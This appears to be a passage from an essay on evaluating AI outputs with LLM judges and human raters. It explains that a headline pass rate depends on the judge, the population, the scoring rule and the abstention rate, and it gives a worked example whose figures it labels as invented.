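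As with Dawid and Skene's method, giving dissenters less weight is reasonable if they are careless but not if they have different values. The AlpacaEval gain can't show why dissenters disagree, because a language model scores that benchmark. Smaller updates and reduced rewards are safer when the developer doesn't know the reason, but the model will also learn less from difficult items that have a right answer.

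### What "99% of outputs meet the requirement" can mean

When a judge defines the requirement, this claim means only that the judge passed 99% of the outputs. If the developer trained the system until its outputs passed, the figure mainly shows that the training worked. For the system whose every output splits people 60 to 40, the figure could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on what it measures:

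| What the developer measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs that the majority judge passes | 100% |
| Outputs that most people accept | 100% |
| Average share of people who accept an output | 60% |
| Outputs that at least 80% of people accept | 0% |

It also matters who labels the data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares expert and crowd labels on part of MultiPref and finds that the two majorities chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons, but both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. A developer choosing between chatbots might reasonably ignore the difference. An acceptance test, however, accepts or rejects one output at a time, so the errors don't cancel out for the person who receives a bad reply.

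A defensible claim names the population, the guideline, the scoring rule and the abstention rate. Here is one with invented figures:

> After training ended, we drew 2,000 outputs at random from the system's ordinary traffic. The judge abstained on 12% of them and passed 99% of the rest. We showed each of 400 randomly chosen passed outputs to 20 adults, chosen at random from the population of Canada, who applied version 3 of our harm guideline. We count an output as acceptable if at least 16 of the 20 accept it, and 94% were acceptable (95% confidence interval: 91% to 96%). We did not use these labels to train the judge or the system.

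The judge ruled on 88% of outputs and passed 99% of those, and an estimated 94% of the passed outputs were acceptable. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated 82% of all outputs that were both passed and acceptable, compared with the original headline figure of 99%. The developer should also disclose whether users received the outputs on which the judge abstained.

Labels collected before training describe outputs that the system may no longer produce, so the developer needs new labels after each round of training against the judge. If the developer publishes all 20 labels for each output, readers who think 80% support is too low can apply a stricter cutoff.
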